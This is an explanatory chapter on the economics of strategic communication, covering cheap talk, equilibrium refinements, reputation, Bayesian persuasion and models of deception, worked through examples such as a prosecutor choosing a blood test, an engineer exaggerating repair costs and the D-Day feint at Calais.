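The intuitive criterion, which ruled out pooling in Spence's job market, does not help here because it applies only to unexpected messages. When talk is free, engineers can use every possible message without changing the outcome, for instance by choosing at random among many phrases with the same meaning, so no message is unexpected.

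Farrell (1993), in *Meaning and Credibility in Cheap-Talk Games*, instead assumes that the players already share a language. A receiver therefore understands a new statement, or *neologism*, even if nobody was expected to make it, and only has to decide whether to believe it. Farrell treats a neologism as credible if the senders who would gain from being believed are exactly those for whom it is true.

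Suppose that the council and the engineer are babbling, and he says, "The repair costs at most $173,000." If the council believed him, it would spend about $87,000. An engineer whose repair costs exactly $173,000 wants $293,000, halfway between $87,000 and the $500,000 he would otherwise get, so he is indifferent between the two. Engineers with cheaper repairs gain from making the statement and those with more expensive repairs lose, so the council should believe it, and babbling therefore fails the test.

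The two-range equilibrium fails as well, which leaves no equilibrium. An engineer could say, "The repair costs at least $593,000." If the council believed him, it would spend $797,000, and the engineers who prefer this to $630,000 are exactly those whose repairs do cost at least that much.

It isn't clear that the council should believe the second statement. If engineers with the most expensive bridges all used it, only those with costs between $260,000 and $593,000 would still say "more than $260,000", and the council would respond to that phrase with about $427,000. Engineers whose repairs cost between $492,000 and $593,000 would then prefer to use the second statement too, though it would be false for them. The statement passes Farrell's test only while the old phrase keeps its old meaning. In *Signaling Games*, Sobel accepts the economist Matthew Rabin's argument that the test rules out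 too much. But the test does have some predictive value. In the laboratory games in Lai and Lim's *Meaning and credibility in experimental cheap-talk games* (2018), people played a fully revealing equilibrium more often when it passed the test.

Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, proposed a weaker test that applies only to the lowest type. An equilibrium passes if the engineer whose bridge needs no repair does at least as well as he would if he could prove this. He wants to spend $120,000. With proof, he would get nothing, which is $120,000 too little. Babbling gives him $500,000, which is $380,000 too much, so he would rather prove the truth, and babbling fails. With two ranges he gets $130,000, almost exactly what he wants, so this equilibrium passes. In the bridge example, whatever the bias, only the equilibrium with the most ranges passes.

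The test makes sense because the council has little reason to doubt an engineer who says his bridge needs nothing, since engineers generally try to make their repairs look more expensive than they are. If engineers could prove that a repair costs no more than they say, that would eliminate babbling and add no new equilibria. If they could instead prove that it costs no less than they say, the council would learn every cost, through the same unraveling as in the used-car market.

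Chen and colleagues also derive the test from small departures from pure cheap talk. Suppose there is a tiny chance that the engineer always tells the truth, and a tiny chance that the council takes whatever he says literally. Or suppose that he faces a tiny penalty for lying. As these chances or penalties shrink to nothing, the equilibria approach ones that pass the test, provided that engineers with more expensive repairs never send lower messages. The proviso is needed because, in a version with finitely many states, messages and budgets, any equilibrium can survive the tiny chance of honest and credulous players if strategies don't have to follow this order.

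Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022) again restrict players to strategies that follow this order. They show that players reach the same equilibrium if they learn by repeatedly choosing the best reply to what the other has been doing. These results make the most informative equilibrium a reasonable prediction, although each assumes some order in how people use words.

### An adviser who may be an enemy

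The council can discount the engineer's claims because it knows what he wants. Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) considers a person deciding whether to trust someone whose motives she doesn't know. People in his models become credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information, and at some point they may benefit from exploiting that reputation.

An example with two investment tips shows how this works. Each year an adviser tells an investor whether a share will rise or fall, and she can bet on it, up to $1,000 in the first year and $10,000 in the second. She wins her stake if she bets the right way and loses it if she doesn't. Without advice, she would guess right half the time. The adviser may be a friend, who wants her to win and tells her the truth, or an enemy, who gains whatever she loses. She thinks there is a 60 percent chance that he is a friend.

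The reasoning starts from the second year:

1. In the second year an enemy has no future business to protect, so he lies if she is going to follow his tip. She expects this. If she still thinks there is a 60 percent chance that he is a friend, following the tip earns her 0.6 × $10,000 − 0.4 × $10,000, or $2,000 on average, so she follows it.
2. In the first year an enemy who lies gains $1,000. She then knows what he is and ignores him in the second year, so he ends up with $1,000.
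3. If he tells the truth in the first year, he loses $1,000 because she wins her bet. He gains $10,000 by lying in the second year and ends up with $9,000.

An enemy therefore tells the truth when the stake is low and lies when it is high. His accurate first tip gives her no evidence about whether he is a friend, because a friend would have given it too. She still thinks there is a 60 percent chance he is a friend when she makes the large bet.

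Unlike the engineer's vague advice, the second tip is precise and false. The investor believes it more likely to be true than not, and she loses $10,000 by acting on it. She has made no error in reasoning, and she gains $3,000 on average over the two years, counting both kinds of adviser. The conclusion that biased advisers merely become vague depends on the listener knowing what the adviser wants.

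An accurate first tip does raise her trust if some enemies would have lied. Suppose she starts with only a 30 percent belief that the adviser is a friend. If every enemy told the truth in the first year, she would still be at 30 percent in the second and would ignore the tip, so telling the truth would gain an enemy nothing. In equilibrium, an enemy tells the truth in the first year with probability 3/7. After an accurate tip, her belief that he is a friend rises to

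$$\frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7 \times \tfrac{3}{7}} = 0.5$$

At that point she is indifferent between following the second tip and not betting, and she follows it one time in five. An enemy who told the truth in the first year then gains $2,000 on average in the second. Subtracting the $1,000 he gave up leaves $1,000, which is what he could have made by lying at once, so he is willing to choose between the two at random.

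Reputation can also keep a self-interested person honest over a long series of dealings. In *A Reputation for Honesty*, Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2020) study a patient player who tells a series of short-term partners what he is going to do. Being known as honest secures him a high payoff if the partners are unsure which actions are available to him at the time, but it may not if they know.

The investor's small first bet protects her less than it seems to. An enemy will wait if the second stake is more than twice the first, because by waiting he loses the first stake and gives up the equal gain he could have made by lying. If she bets $6,000 in the first year, and again thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the adviser is a friend, an enemy would get $6,000 by lying at once and only $4,000 by waiting. He therefore lies at once, and in the second year she follows only a friend. Her average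 gain over the two years rises from $3,000 to $7,200.

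## The view that persuasion needs no falsehood: Bayesian persuasion

Kamenica and Gentzkow studied a prosecutor who can't lie about his findings or hide them. If he could call anyone guilty without penalty, he would say it about every defendant and the judge would learn nothing, as with the used-car seller who faces no fines. The prosecutor doesn't know who is guilty. He only chooses what to investigate, and the judge knows why he chose it. In their example, a judge who reasons perfectly still convicts twice as many people as are guilty.

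### The prosecutor and the judge

The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and minds both mistakes equally, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. Both start with a prior of 0.3 that the defendant is guilty, so the judge would acquit if she heard nothing more.

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, the prosecutor first chooses how to investigate, including whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run and what to ask an expert witness. The law then requires him to report the full outcome.

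Suppose the culprit always left blood at the scene. A DNA test would settle every case, and the judge would convict only the 30 percent of defendants who are guilty. The prosecutor could instead order a blood-type test, which always matches the culprit but also matches three in seven innocent people. Out of 100 defendants, all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones match. Half of those who match are guilty, so the judge convicts all 60. She acquits the other 40, who are certainly innocent. She therefore convicts 60 percent of defendants even though she knows that only 30 percent are guilty.

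No investigation can win more convictions than this. The judge convicts a group of people who look alike to her only if at least half of them are guilty, and only 30 defendants are guilty, so she can convict at most 60. To reach 60, the prosecutor must get all 30 guilty defendants into the convicted group along with 30 innocent ones. The judge is therefore certain of a defendant's innocence when she acquits, but considers guilt and innocence equally likely when she convicts. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the best investigation has similar properties in a much wider class of problems.

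They assume that an undecided judge convicts. The prosecutor hardly needs this assumption, since a slightly more accurate blood test would make her prefer conviction and still win him almost 60 percent of cases. In *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion*, Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2024) show that the sender's equilibrium payoff is the same without the assumption, as long as each action the receiver might take is the only best one at some belief. Conviction and acquittal both meet that condition.

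### Choosing the judge's beliefs

The blood test moves the judge's belief to 0 in 40 percent of cases and to 0.5 in 60 percent. The average is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3, which is her prior, as it must be for anyone who follows Bayes' rule. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove the converse as well: if a set of posteriors averages to the prior, some investigation produces it. Bayes' rule, run backward, gives the recipe:

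$$\Pr(\text{match} \mid \text{innocent}) = \frac{\Pr(\text{innocent} \mid \text{match}) \times \Pr(\text{match})}{\Pr(\text{innocent})} = \frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.7} = \frac{3}{7}$$

So the prosecutor can choose the beliefs he wants the judge to end up with and then work out the test. He gains because every belief below 0.5 leads to the same verdict. Lowering her belief from 0.3 to 0 in some cases doesn't hurt him, since she would have acquitted anyway, and it lets him raise her belief to 0.5 in others.

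We can find the solution on a graph with the judge's probability of guilt on the horizontal axis and the prosecutor's chance of a conviction on the vertical axis. The chance of a conviction is 0 when the probability of guilt is below 0.5, and 1 when it is 0.5 or higher. Without an investigation, the judge's probability stays at 0.3, so the chance of a conviction is 0.

An investigation with two possible results moves the judge's belief to one of two points on the graph. The height at 0.3 of the straight line between those points is the prosecutor's average payoff, because the same probabilities that average the two beliefs to 0.3 also average the two payoffs. The DNA test moves her belief to 0 or 1, and the line between those points has a height of 0.3 at the prior. The blood test moves it to 0 or 0.5, which gives a steeper line with a height of 0.6 at the prior.

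Now stretch a string tightly over the top of the graph. It rises straight from 0 at the left edge to 1 above the threshold, then runs level. This is the *concave closure* of the prosecutor's payoff, the lowest curve that never lies below the graph and never bends upward. If μ is the prior, its height is

$$V(\mu) = \begin{cases} 2\mu & \text{if } \mu \le 0.5 \\ 1 & \text{if } \mu > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

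The height of the string at the prior is the most the prosecutor can get from any investigation. He gains from investigating wherever the string is above the graph, which here is at any prior between 0 and 0.5. If the prior were 0.45, the judge would convict 90 percent of defendants under the best investigation.

A stricter judge moves the step to the right. If she convicted only at 0.9 or above, the string's height at the prior would be 0.3/0.9, so she would convict a third of defendants. The prosecutor would order a test that matched only one innocent person in 21. He has to know her threshold to choose the right test.

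The sender's best investigation depends on the shape of his payoff graph. If the graph is a smooth arch, every line between two of its points lies below it, and he does best to reveal nothing. If it curves upward, he does best to reveal everything. The bridge engineer's graph curves upward, so before he saw the bridge, he would gladly have given up the ability to exaggerate.

Kamenica and Gentzkow also consider a lobbyist who can pay for a study to influence a politician, who will adopt whatever policy the evidence favors. The lobbyist wants policy to respond to the evidence too, but less than she does. His best choice is to fund a study that reveals everything if he wants more than half of her response, and to fund no study if he wants less than half. In this example he never gains by slanting a study. Industry-funded studies often seem to favor the industry, though, and Kamenica and Gentzkow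 suggest several possible reasons: the intended audience may not be fully rational, the sponsors may be able to distort results afterwards, or their payoffs may differ from those in the example.

### The same prosecutor under three rules

The rules of communication from the earlier models give the same prosecutor very different results. For every 100 defendants:

| Rule | Convictions | Innocent people convicted | Guilty people acquitted | Correct verdicts |
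|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free talk | 0 | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| Provable evidence | 30 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Commitment | 60 | 30 | 0 | 70 |

In the first two rows, the prosecutor knows who is guilty. When he can claim anything without proof, the judge learns nothing from his claims and acquits everyone. When he can prove guilt, unraveling reveals the truth, as it did with the used cars, and she convicts exactly the 30 guilty defendants.

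In the third row, the prosecutor wins the most convictions even though he knows nothing that the judge doesn't when he makes his only decision, so the extra convictions can't come from superior knowledge. They don't come from a duty to report honestly either. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that he would still get 60 percent if he could withhold results, provided that the judge knew which test he had ordered and could check whatever he did report. If he ordered a blood test and then said nothing about it, she would infer that there was no match. When he has only provable evidence, the judge knows that he has the full truth and infers from his silence that it would hurt his case. Commitment lets him avoid this by publicly choosing a test that won't reveal the full truth to either of them.

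It follows, as Fréchette and colleagues point out, that when the judge cannot check the sender's statements, more commitment leads him to convey more information, because it gives her a reason to listen. If she can check them, more commitment leads him to convey less, because he can bind himself to leave things out. At full commitment he conveys the same amount whether or not she can check.

A prosecutor who knew the truth could even win his 60 convictions without accusing anyone. He would commit in advance to proving the innocence of 40 of the 70 innocent defendants and saying nothing about the other 60 defendants. Half of those 60 would be guilty, so the judge would convict them all.

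The choice of words doesn't matter in this model. *Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) points out that in classical models of this kind, a signal affects beliefs only through its correlation with the state. The judge would respond in the same way whether the laboratory printed "match" or "blue" on its form. The model also lacks the babbling equilibrium that cheap talk always has, because the prosecutor's public choice of test settles what each result means.

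### Who can commit

Commitment is a strong assumption, but Kamenica and Gentzkow give several settings where it roughly holds. The Supreme Court's 1963 ruling in *Brady v. Maryland* requires American prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favors the accused. A school can adopt a coarse grading policy before it knows how its students will do. Major medical journals publish clinical trials only if researchers registered them before enrolling any patients. A soft drink company that holds a public taste test lets its audience see both the test and the result.

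Even in these settings, the sender may not control everything the receiver learns. If an unexpected witness came forward, *Brady* would oblige the prosecutor to report it, whether or not it helped his case. The judge could also investigate for herself. After a match she is exactly undecided, so even a little more evidence would improve her verdicts.

Commitment can also be unreliable. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) studies a sender who publicly commissions a report but may get the chance to replace it with one of his choosing. The receiver can't tell whether he has done so. The sender's *credibility* is the probability that the original report gets through. The model is Bayesian persuasion when credibility is 1 and cheap talk when it is 0.

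Suppose that the prosecutor's credibility is 80 percent. In the other 20 percent of cases he reports a match whatever the laboratory found, so 14 of the 70 innocent defendants get a false match. The judge will convict on a match as long as no more than 30 innocent people have one. That leaves room for 16 false matches among the other 56 innocent defendants, so the prosecutor orders a test that matches two innocent people in seven. Applying their condition to other levels of credibility gives this pattern:

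| Credibility | Innocent people whom the test itself matches | Defendants convicted |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 in 7 | 60% |
| 80% | 2 in 7 | 60% |
| 57% (4/7) | none | 60% |
| 50% | none | none |

As his credibility falls, the prosecutor compensates by ordering a more accurate test, until at 4/7 he needs a perfect one. Below that level, tampering alone puts more than 30 innocent people among the matches. At 50 percent, the matches would include 35 innocent people and the 30 guilty defendants, so the judge would acquit everyone. Lipnowski and colleagues show that such a collapse happens at some prior and some level of credibility in every version of their model where commitment benefits the sender. It rarely happens right at full credibility, so the results for perfect commitment usually hold when the sender's credibility is slightly in doubt.

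The judge in the prosecutor's case gains nothing from these doubts, but other receivers can. In an example by the same economists, a head of state commissions a report from the central bank to encourage a firm to invest. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad, and the firm can make a large investment, a small one or none. With full credibility, the leader chooses a vague report that leads to a large investment half the time and a small one otherwise. The firm's average profit is 1/4, the same as with no report. If credibility falls to 2/3, the firm would no longer trust good news from a vague report, so the leader orders one that reveals the true state of the economy unless she interferes. The firm then makes a large investment after good news and none after bad news, and its average profit rises to 1/3.

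A receiver who can't watch how a sender produces messages may still be able to count them. In *Credible Persuasion*, Lin and Liu (2022) give the example of a university whose grading nobody can monitor, although anyone can see what fraction of its grades are A's. They call a scheme credible if the sender can't gain by secretly reassigning messages while keeping the totals the same. The prosecutor's scheme is credible because he could only swap a guilty defendant's match for an innocent one's, and he values all convictions equally.

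A used-car seller can fail the same test with the same numbers. Suppose 30 percent of cars are good, the price is fixed, and buyers want a car only if it is at least 50 percent likely to be good. With commitment, the seller would pass all the good cars and three in seven of the bad ones, and sell 60 percent of her stock. But only good cars are worth anything to her unsold, so she would secretly fail every good car and pass bad ones in their place, keeping the total passed at 60 percent. Buyers can work this out, and Lin and Liu show that no car sells. A school that would rather place its able students than its weak ones has no reason to make such a swap, so its scheme remains credible.

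Reputation can also replace commitment. In *Persuasion for the long run*, Best and Quigley study a sender who meets one receiver after another and whose only reason to be accurate is a public record of past accuracy. If the record shows everything, sustaining persuasion often requires periods of punishment that leave the players worse off, even when everyone can see exactly how accurate the sender was. If the record shows only coarse summary statistics, as on many websites, the sender can get the full benefit of Bayesian persuasion without those losses.

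### How hard it is to find the best scheme

In the courtroom a few lines of algebra are enough. Let x be the probability that the investigation recommends conviction for a guilty defendant, and y the probability that it does so for an innocent one. The prosecutor has to

$$\text{maximize } 0.3x + 0.7y \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0.3x \ge 0.7y, \quad 0 \le x, y \le 1$$

The first condition means the judge is willing to follow a recommendation to convict. The solution is x = 1 and y = 3/7. *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* (Dughmi and Xu, 2015) points out that every finite problem of this kind is a linear program with one unknown for each combination of state and recommended action. Computers solve linear programs quickly, so the difficulty comes from the number of states.

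In their example, a financial adviser recommends one of two stocks to an investor. Each stock is equally likely to be one of three types. Low stocks return 0 in the short term, medium ones slightly more than 1, and high ones 2, but only medium stocks do well in the long term. The investor cares about the short term and the adviser about the long term. If the adviser reveals everything, or nothing, the investor ends up with a medium stock a third of the time. The adviser's best scheme is to recommend the medium stock when there is exactly one and otherwise pick a stock at random. The investor is willing to follow this advice and ends up with a medium stock five times in nine.

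Two stocks of three types make nine states, but 20 stocks make about 3.5 billion. Dughmi and Xu found that the difficulty depends on how the options are related:

- If the options are independent and all have the same odds, as the two stocks do, a computer can carry out the best scheme efficiently however many there are.
- If they are independent but have different odds, even calculating how much the best scheme would earn the sender is *#P-hard*. This means that it is at least as hard as a large family of counting problems for which nobody knows a fast method.
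- If they are related in arbitrary ways and the sender can only draw random examples of the state, a computer can efficiently find a scheme that is nearly the best, provided that the receiver will follow advice that is nearly the best for him. If he insists on advice that is exactly the best, no fixed number of examples guarantees the sender a nearly optimal result.

Other versions of the problem are harder to approximate. When a sender has to persuade many people with one public message, guaranteeing even a fixed fraction of the best result is NP-hard, according to a theorem that *Algorithmic Bayesian persuasion with combinatorial actions* (2021) credits to later work by Dughmi and Xu. In *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024), a sender reports a selection from a list of true facts to a receiver, who updates on the facts themselves. Deciding whether any selection would raise the receiver's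 belief to a given level is NP-complete.

These worst-case results rule out a fast method that always finds the best scheme, unless some widely held beliefs in computer science are wrong. But they give little protection to a receiver who faces a small problem or will accept advice almost as good as the best.

### Whether the judge has a complaint

The judge reaches the right verdict in 70 of 100 cases with or without the blood test. The prosecutor couldn't have made her worse off, because she was free to ignore the result. But the test changes her mistakes from freeing 30 guilty people to imprisoning 30 innocent people. Defendants would not share the judge's view that these mistakes are equally bad.

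A more cautious judge does no better by her own standards. A threshold of 0.9 means she considers convicting an innocent person nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. The prosecutor's best test then leads her to convict 3.3 innocent people for every 100 defendants, which she considers as bad as acquitting 30 guilty people, as she would have done without him. Kamenica and Gentzkow find the same pattern when a company designs a free trial for its product. The trial shows some customers that the product is wrong for them and leaves the rest only just willing to buy, so customers as a group gain nothing. They add that if persuasion systematically harms people in practice, limited rationality may be the reason.

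The complaint against the prosecutor is that he could have ordered the DNA test, and the judge would then have been right every time. He chose the blood test because it would leave her unable to tell 30 innocent people from 30 guilty ones. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025), which uses this theory to test language models as persuaders, describes such influence as working "without resorting to deception". That is right if deception requires a false statement, but less clearly so under definitions that consider what the judge could have known.

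The judge could get the DNA test if she could also commit. Suppose she made a binding announcement beforehand that she would acquit anyone whose guilt was not certain. The blood test would then win no convictions, so the prosecutor would order the DNA test and get his 30 convictions. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that full disclosure is always an equilibrium when both sides can commit and there is one outcome that the sender likes least. If the judge could not commit, her threat would not be credible, because she would rather convict than keep her word when a blood test made a matching defendant 60 percent likely to be guilty.

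## The view that deception needs a mistaken audience

Every receiver in the models so far holds beliefs that are right on average. The judge knows that half the people she convicts are innocent, and the investor who loses $10,000 on a false tip had correctly judged how likely her adviser was to be an enemy. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, argue that such models leave out deception, which they define as creating and exploiting false beliefs, because players in equilibrium have no false beliefs to exploit. This definition is disputed, but economists who share the concern have built models in which part of the audience reasons badly, and have worked out what each kind of error allows a sender to do.

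Crawford (2019), in *Deceived while Rational?*, gives the example of the fake army that the Allies placed in the Thames Estuary before D-Day in 1944 to suggest that they would invade at Calais. The Germans overdefended Calais, and the Allies landed in Normandy. Equilibrium theory has trouble explaining this because each side's gain was roughly the other's loss. In such a game, cheap talk achieves no more than meaningless messages would, so the Germans should have ignored the fake army. The theory also doesn't explain why liars usually lie in the direction that would help them if they were believed, since swapping the meanings of cheap-talk messages leaves the outcome the same.

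### When exaggeration has a price

Suppose that the bridge engineer risks an audit, so that exaggerating costs him something. If he reports m when the repair costs t, and the council spends a, his loss is

$$(a - t - b)^2 + k(m - t)^2$$

The number k measures how severe the penalty for lying is. To keep the answer simple, let t be any number, with no lowest or highest repair cost.

Suppose the council expects every engineer to add the same amount d to the true cost. It subtracts d from each report and so spends exactly what the repair needs. That is b less than the engineer wants. If he raised his report slightly, his loss from the budget would fall at the rate 2b, and his loss from lying would rise at the rate 2kd. He is content to add d, as the council expects, only if the two rates are equal:

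$$2b = 2kd, \quad \text{so} \quad d = \frac{b}{k}$$

With a bias of 0.12 and a k of 0.5, every engineer adds $240,000. If a bridge needs $400,000, he reports $640,000 and the council spends $400,000. The exaggeration gains him nothing, but if he reported the true figure, the council would still subtract $240,000 and spend only $160,000.

When lying carried no penalty, this council could learn only which of two ranges the cost fell in. Now every report is false, but the council learns the exact cost. The engineer bears a loss from lying, much as Spence's able applicants bear the cost of their schooling, and his loss is larger when the penalty is weaker. It equals k times (b/k)², or b²/k, which is 0.029 when k is 0.5. When k is 0.1, the loss rises to 0.144 because he has to add $1.2 million to the true cost.

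A credulous council would take the report literally and spend $640,000, which is b/k too much and more than the $520,000 the engineer wants. A lie to such a listener also misleads it. Sobel observes that a lie leads a credulous receiver to give the truth no probability.

### When credulity is the price

The same exaggeration can arise when lying carries no penalty, as long as some listeners are credulous. Suppose a financial analyst tells the whole market what a share is worth, and wants investors on average to value it at $2 more than its true value. One investor in five takes his figure literally, and the rest work out the true value from it. Kartik and colleagues show that he overstates the value by his bias ($2) divided by the credulous fraction of investors (0.2), which is $10. If the share is worth $50, he says $60. Credulous investors value it at $60 and the others at $50, so the average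 is $52, as he wants.

If only one investor in twenty were credulous, the analyst would say $90, and the average would again be $52. The fewer credulous investors there are, the further he misleads each of them. The engineer's bias in the cheap-talk model won him no extra money on average, but the analyst gets what he wants every time, even though most of his audience knows exactly what the share is worth.

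This result gives regulators a reason to step in. Some banks both rate companies and seek business from them, which biases their analysts. If all clients were rational, the bias would only make the ratings less informative, so a bank would have its own reason to separate the two activities. If some clients are credulous, a bank may prefer to keep the bias. A rule requiring the separation would protect those clients, while the others could work out what the ratings mean with or without it.

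The sender does worse when he faces a single listener who may or may not be credulous. If the council has a one-in-five chance of being credulous, the engineer again exaggerates by b/0.2, now $600,000. A rational council spends exactly what the repair needs, which is $120,000 less than he wants, and a credulous one spends $480,000 more than he wants. He can't exaggerate less, because a rational council would still subtract $600,000. Kartik and colleagues add that the engineer only has to believe, perhaps wrongly, that the council could be credulous.

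### Lowest and highest costs

The formula b/k changes if repair costs have limits, such as a minimum of zero. An engineer whose bridge needs no repair then has no reason to exaggerate, because the council cannot believe the cost is below zero. In Kartik and colleagues' solution for this case, the exaggeration starts at zero and climbs toward b/k as the repair cost rises. If b/k is $240,000, the exaggeration reaches nine-tenths of that amount when the repair costs about $337,000.

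An upper limit on repair costs matters more. If no repair can cost more than $1 million, an engineer whose bridge needs $900,000 has no room to add $240,000. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) shows that engineers with cheaper repairs still reveal the exact cost through their inflated figures, while those with the most expensive repairs all claim the maximum, however severe the penalty.

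For the bridge with a k of 0.5, everyone whose repair costs more than about $710,000 reports $1 million, and a rational council spends about $860,000 on each of these bridges. A credulous council would spend $1 million on each, overspending by up to $290,000 on the cheapest repairs and by nothing on the most expensive. The lighter the penalty, the more people report $1 million and the further reports stray from the truth, becoming greatly inflated as the penalty approaches zero.

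### A feint at Calais

Crawford (2003), in *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, models lies about what the sender is going to do, rather than lies about a fact like the engineer's. His example is D-Day. The table gives the Allies' gain, which is also the Germans' loss. A surprise attack at Calais is worth more than one at Normandy because the crossing is easier.

| | Germans defend Calais | Germans defend Normandy |
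|---|---|---|
| **Allies attack Calais** | 0 | 1.4 |
| **Allies attack Normandy** | 1 | 0 |

If everyone reasons perfectly, both sides choose at random and a fake army makes no difference. The Allies attack Calais 42 percent of the time and gain 0.58 on average.

Crawford adds players who follow simpler rules. Some receivers believe any message they get, and others invert it because they assume an enemy is lying. Some senders always tell the truth and others always lie, but both kinds attack Calais, the better prize. The remaining senders and receivers are strategic, meaning that they know how common each kind of player is and choose their best reply.

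Suppose that 45 percent of receivers are believers, 15 percent are inverters and 40 percent are strategic. Among senders, 60 percent are liars, 20 percent are truthful and 20 percent are strategic. A strategic sender has two lies to choose from:

- She can feint at Normandy and attack Calais. Believers will defend Normandy. Strategic receivers won't, because they know that every sender who feints at Normandy attacks Calais. She gains 1.4 × 0.45, or 0.63.
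- She can feint at Calais and attack Normandy. Believers will defend Calais, and so will strategic receivers. She gains 0.45 + 0.40, or 0.85.

A strategic receiver defends Calais even though he knows that the threat may be a feint. Half of the senders who threaten Calais are truthful and will attack there, and the other half are strategic and will attack Normandy. He loses 1 if he defends Calais and the attack comes at Normandy, but 1.4 if he defends Normandy and the attack comes at Calais, so he does better to defend Calais. The strategic sender beats him even though he has made no mistake, because he cannot tell her apart from the truthful senders.

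This explains why the Allies might have settled for the less valuable landing. Lying about Calais is the better strategy if believers outnumber inverters but are not too common, and if strategic senders are rare enough compared with truthful ones. In lecture slides of the same title, Crawford (2001) calculates these limits for a population with three believers to every inverter and three liars to every truthful sender. Believers must make up less than 58 percent of receivers, and strategic senders less than 26 percent of senders. With more believers than that, the Allies do better to feint at Normandy and attack Calais, which succeeds only against believers.

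If strategic players are common enough on both sides, lying no longer helps the liar, and everyone's average result is the same as if nobody had sent a message. Believers then do no worse than anyone else. Crawford suggests that mistaken players could therefore survive in the long run, because a population would stop becoming more sophisticated once sophistication brought no advantage.

### How many steps ahead

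Crawford's simpler players start from the literal meaning of a message and reason a few steps from there. In the bridge example, if the engineer can report any figure without penalty and expects the council to believe him, he adds $120,000. A council that expects this subtracts $120,000. An engineer who thinks one step further adds $240,000, and if he faces a council that subtracts only $120,000, he gets the extra $120,000 he wants. That council allowed for his bias but still spent too much, because it stopped reasoning one step too soon.

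Crawford uses experimental evidence to limit which errors his theory can assume, because a theorist free to choose any error could explain anything. People new to a game tend to start with a naive picture of the other player and reason only a few steps beyond it, though the number of steps varies from person to person. He accepts that players who meet the same game often enough can learn to play an equilibrium, so his theory is mainly about unfamiliar situations.

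### Correct averages, wrong conclusions

Ettinger and Jehiel (2010), in *A Theory of Deception*, limit the error in another way. Their players know only roughly how others behave, but what they know has to be true. Sobel sets out one of their examples, which we can retell with a smuggler who crosses a border on two successive nights. Each night he takes the main road or the back road, and a guard watches one of the two. The table gives the smuggler's gain, which is also the guard's loss.

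| | Guard on back road | Guard on main road |
|---|---|---|
| **Smuggler on main road** | 5 | 3 |
| **Smuggler on back road** | 0 | 7 |

Half of all smugglers take the main road on both nights out of habit, and the other half are strategic. The guard has accurate records of how often each kind uses each road, but the records combine the two nights.

In the equilibrium that Ettinger and Jehiel describe, a strategic smuggler takes the main road on the first night and the back road on the second. The guard's records therefore show, correctly, that habitual smugglers always use the main road and strategic ones use it half the time. She assumes that this is how they behave on any given night. When she sees a smuggler on the main road on the first night, she applies Bayes' rule:

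$$\Pr(\text{habitual} \mid \text{main road}) = \frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5} = \frac{2}{3}$$

The right answer is 1/2, because every smuggler takes the main road on the first night and seeing him there tells her nothing.

For the second night, she puts the chance that he will take the main road again at 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2, or 5/6. She expects to lose 3.67 if she watches the main road and 4.17 if she watches the back road, so she watches the main road. The chance is in fact only 1/2, so she loses 5 on average, when she would have lost 2.5 by watching the back road. A strategic smuggler passes unguarded and gains 7.

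The same records mislead her on the first night. She expects a smuggler to take the main road three times in four, so watching the back road seems slightly better. Since he always takes the main road that night, she loses 5 when she could have lost 3. A strategic smuggler gains 12 over the two nights, compared with about 7.8 in equilibrium against a guard who reasoned perfectly.

He has said nothing, and his first trip is exactly what a habitual smuggler would do. The deception works because the guard treats his behavior as a fixed trait when it depends on which night it is. Ettinger and Jehiel connect this with the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain what people do by their character and overlook their situation. In *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* (2021), they later found that a model in which three-quarters of people reason this coarsely could account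 for how their subjects played a related game.

### Supplying the interpretation

The guard draws her own conclusions from her records, but a sender may also offer to interpret them for her. In *Using Models to Persuade*, Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021) study a sender who proposes an explanation of facts the receiver already has, without adding new ones. The receiver adopts his explanation if it makes those facts more likely than her own does.

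Suppose an investment fund did worse than the market for three years and then better for three years. An investor assumes that the fund has some fixed chance p of beating the market each year, and that p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A salesman tells her that the fund changed its method after the third year, so that the later years have a p of their own. The chances of this exact record under her explanation and under his are

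$$\int_0^1 p^3(1-p)^3\,dp = \frac{1}{140} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \int_0^1 (1-p)^3\,dp \times \int_0^1 p^3\,dp = \frac{1}{16}$$

She accepts his explanation because it fits the fund's record almost nine times as well as hers. Under hers, three good years out of six gave the fund a 1/2 chance of beating the market next year. Since only the last three years count under his, the chance rises to 4/5.

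Her mistake is to judge the story by its fit alone, when the salesman chose the date after seeing the results. If the fund's results were no better than coin tosses, then for 34 of the 64 possible six-year records he could find a date that fitted better than her explanation and raised her forecast. But after six bad years in a row, no change of method during those years fits as well as a fixed chance, so she would reject the story. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that a receiver who knows the true explanation is easiest to mislead when that explanation fits the facts poorly. A true explanation that relies heavily on luck often fits poorly, because it makes no particular record very likely.

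### Punishing lies or false impressions

If the harm lies in false beliefs, a legislator might want to punish people for causing them rather than for saying things that are literally untrue. Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026), in *Truth and Deception*, examine both kinds of penalty and find that they have opposite effects.

In their model, a manager reports on a company to investors and gains if they think more highly of it. The accounting rules are imperfect, so the figure they prescribe may be above or below the company's real value, by an amount that the manager knows and investors don't. The manager faces two penalties. The penalty for untruth grows with the square of the gap between the report and the prescribed figure. The penalty for false impressions grows with the square of the gap between what investors come to believe and what the manager believes.

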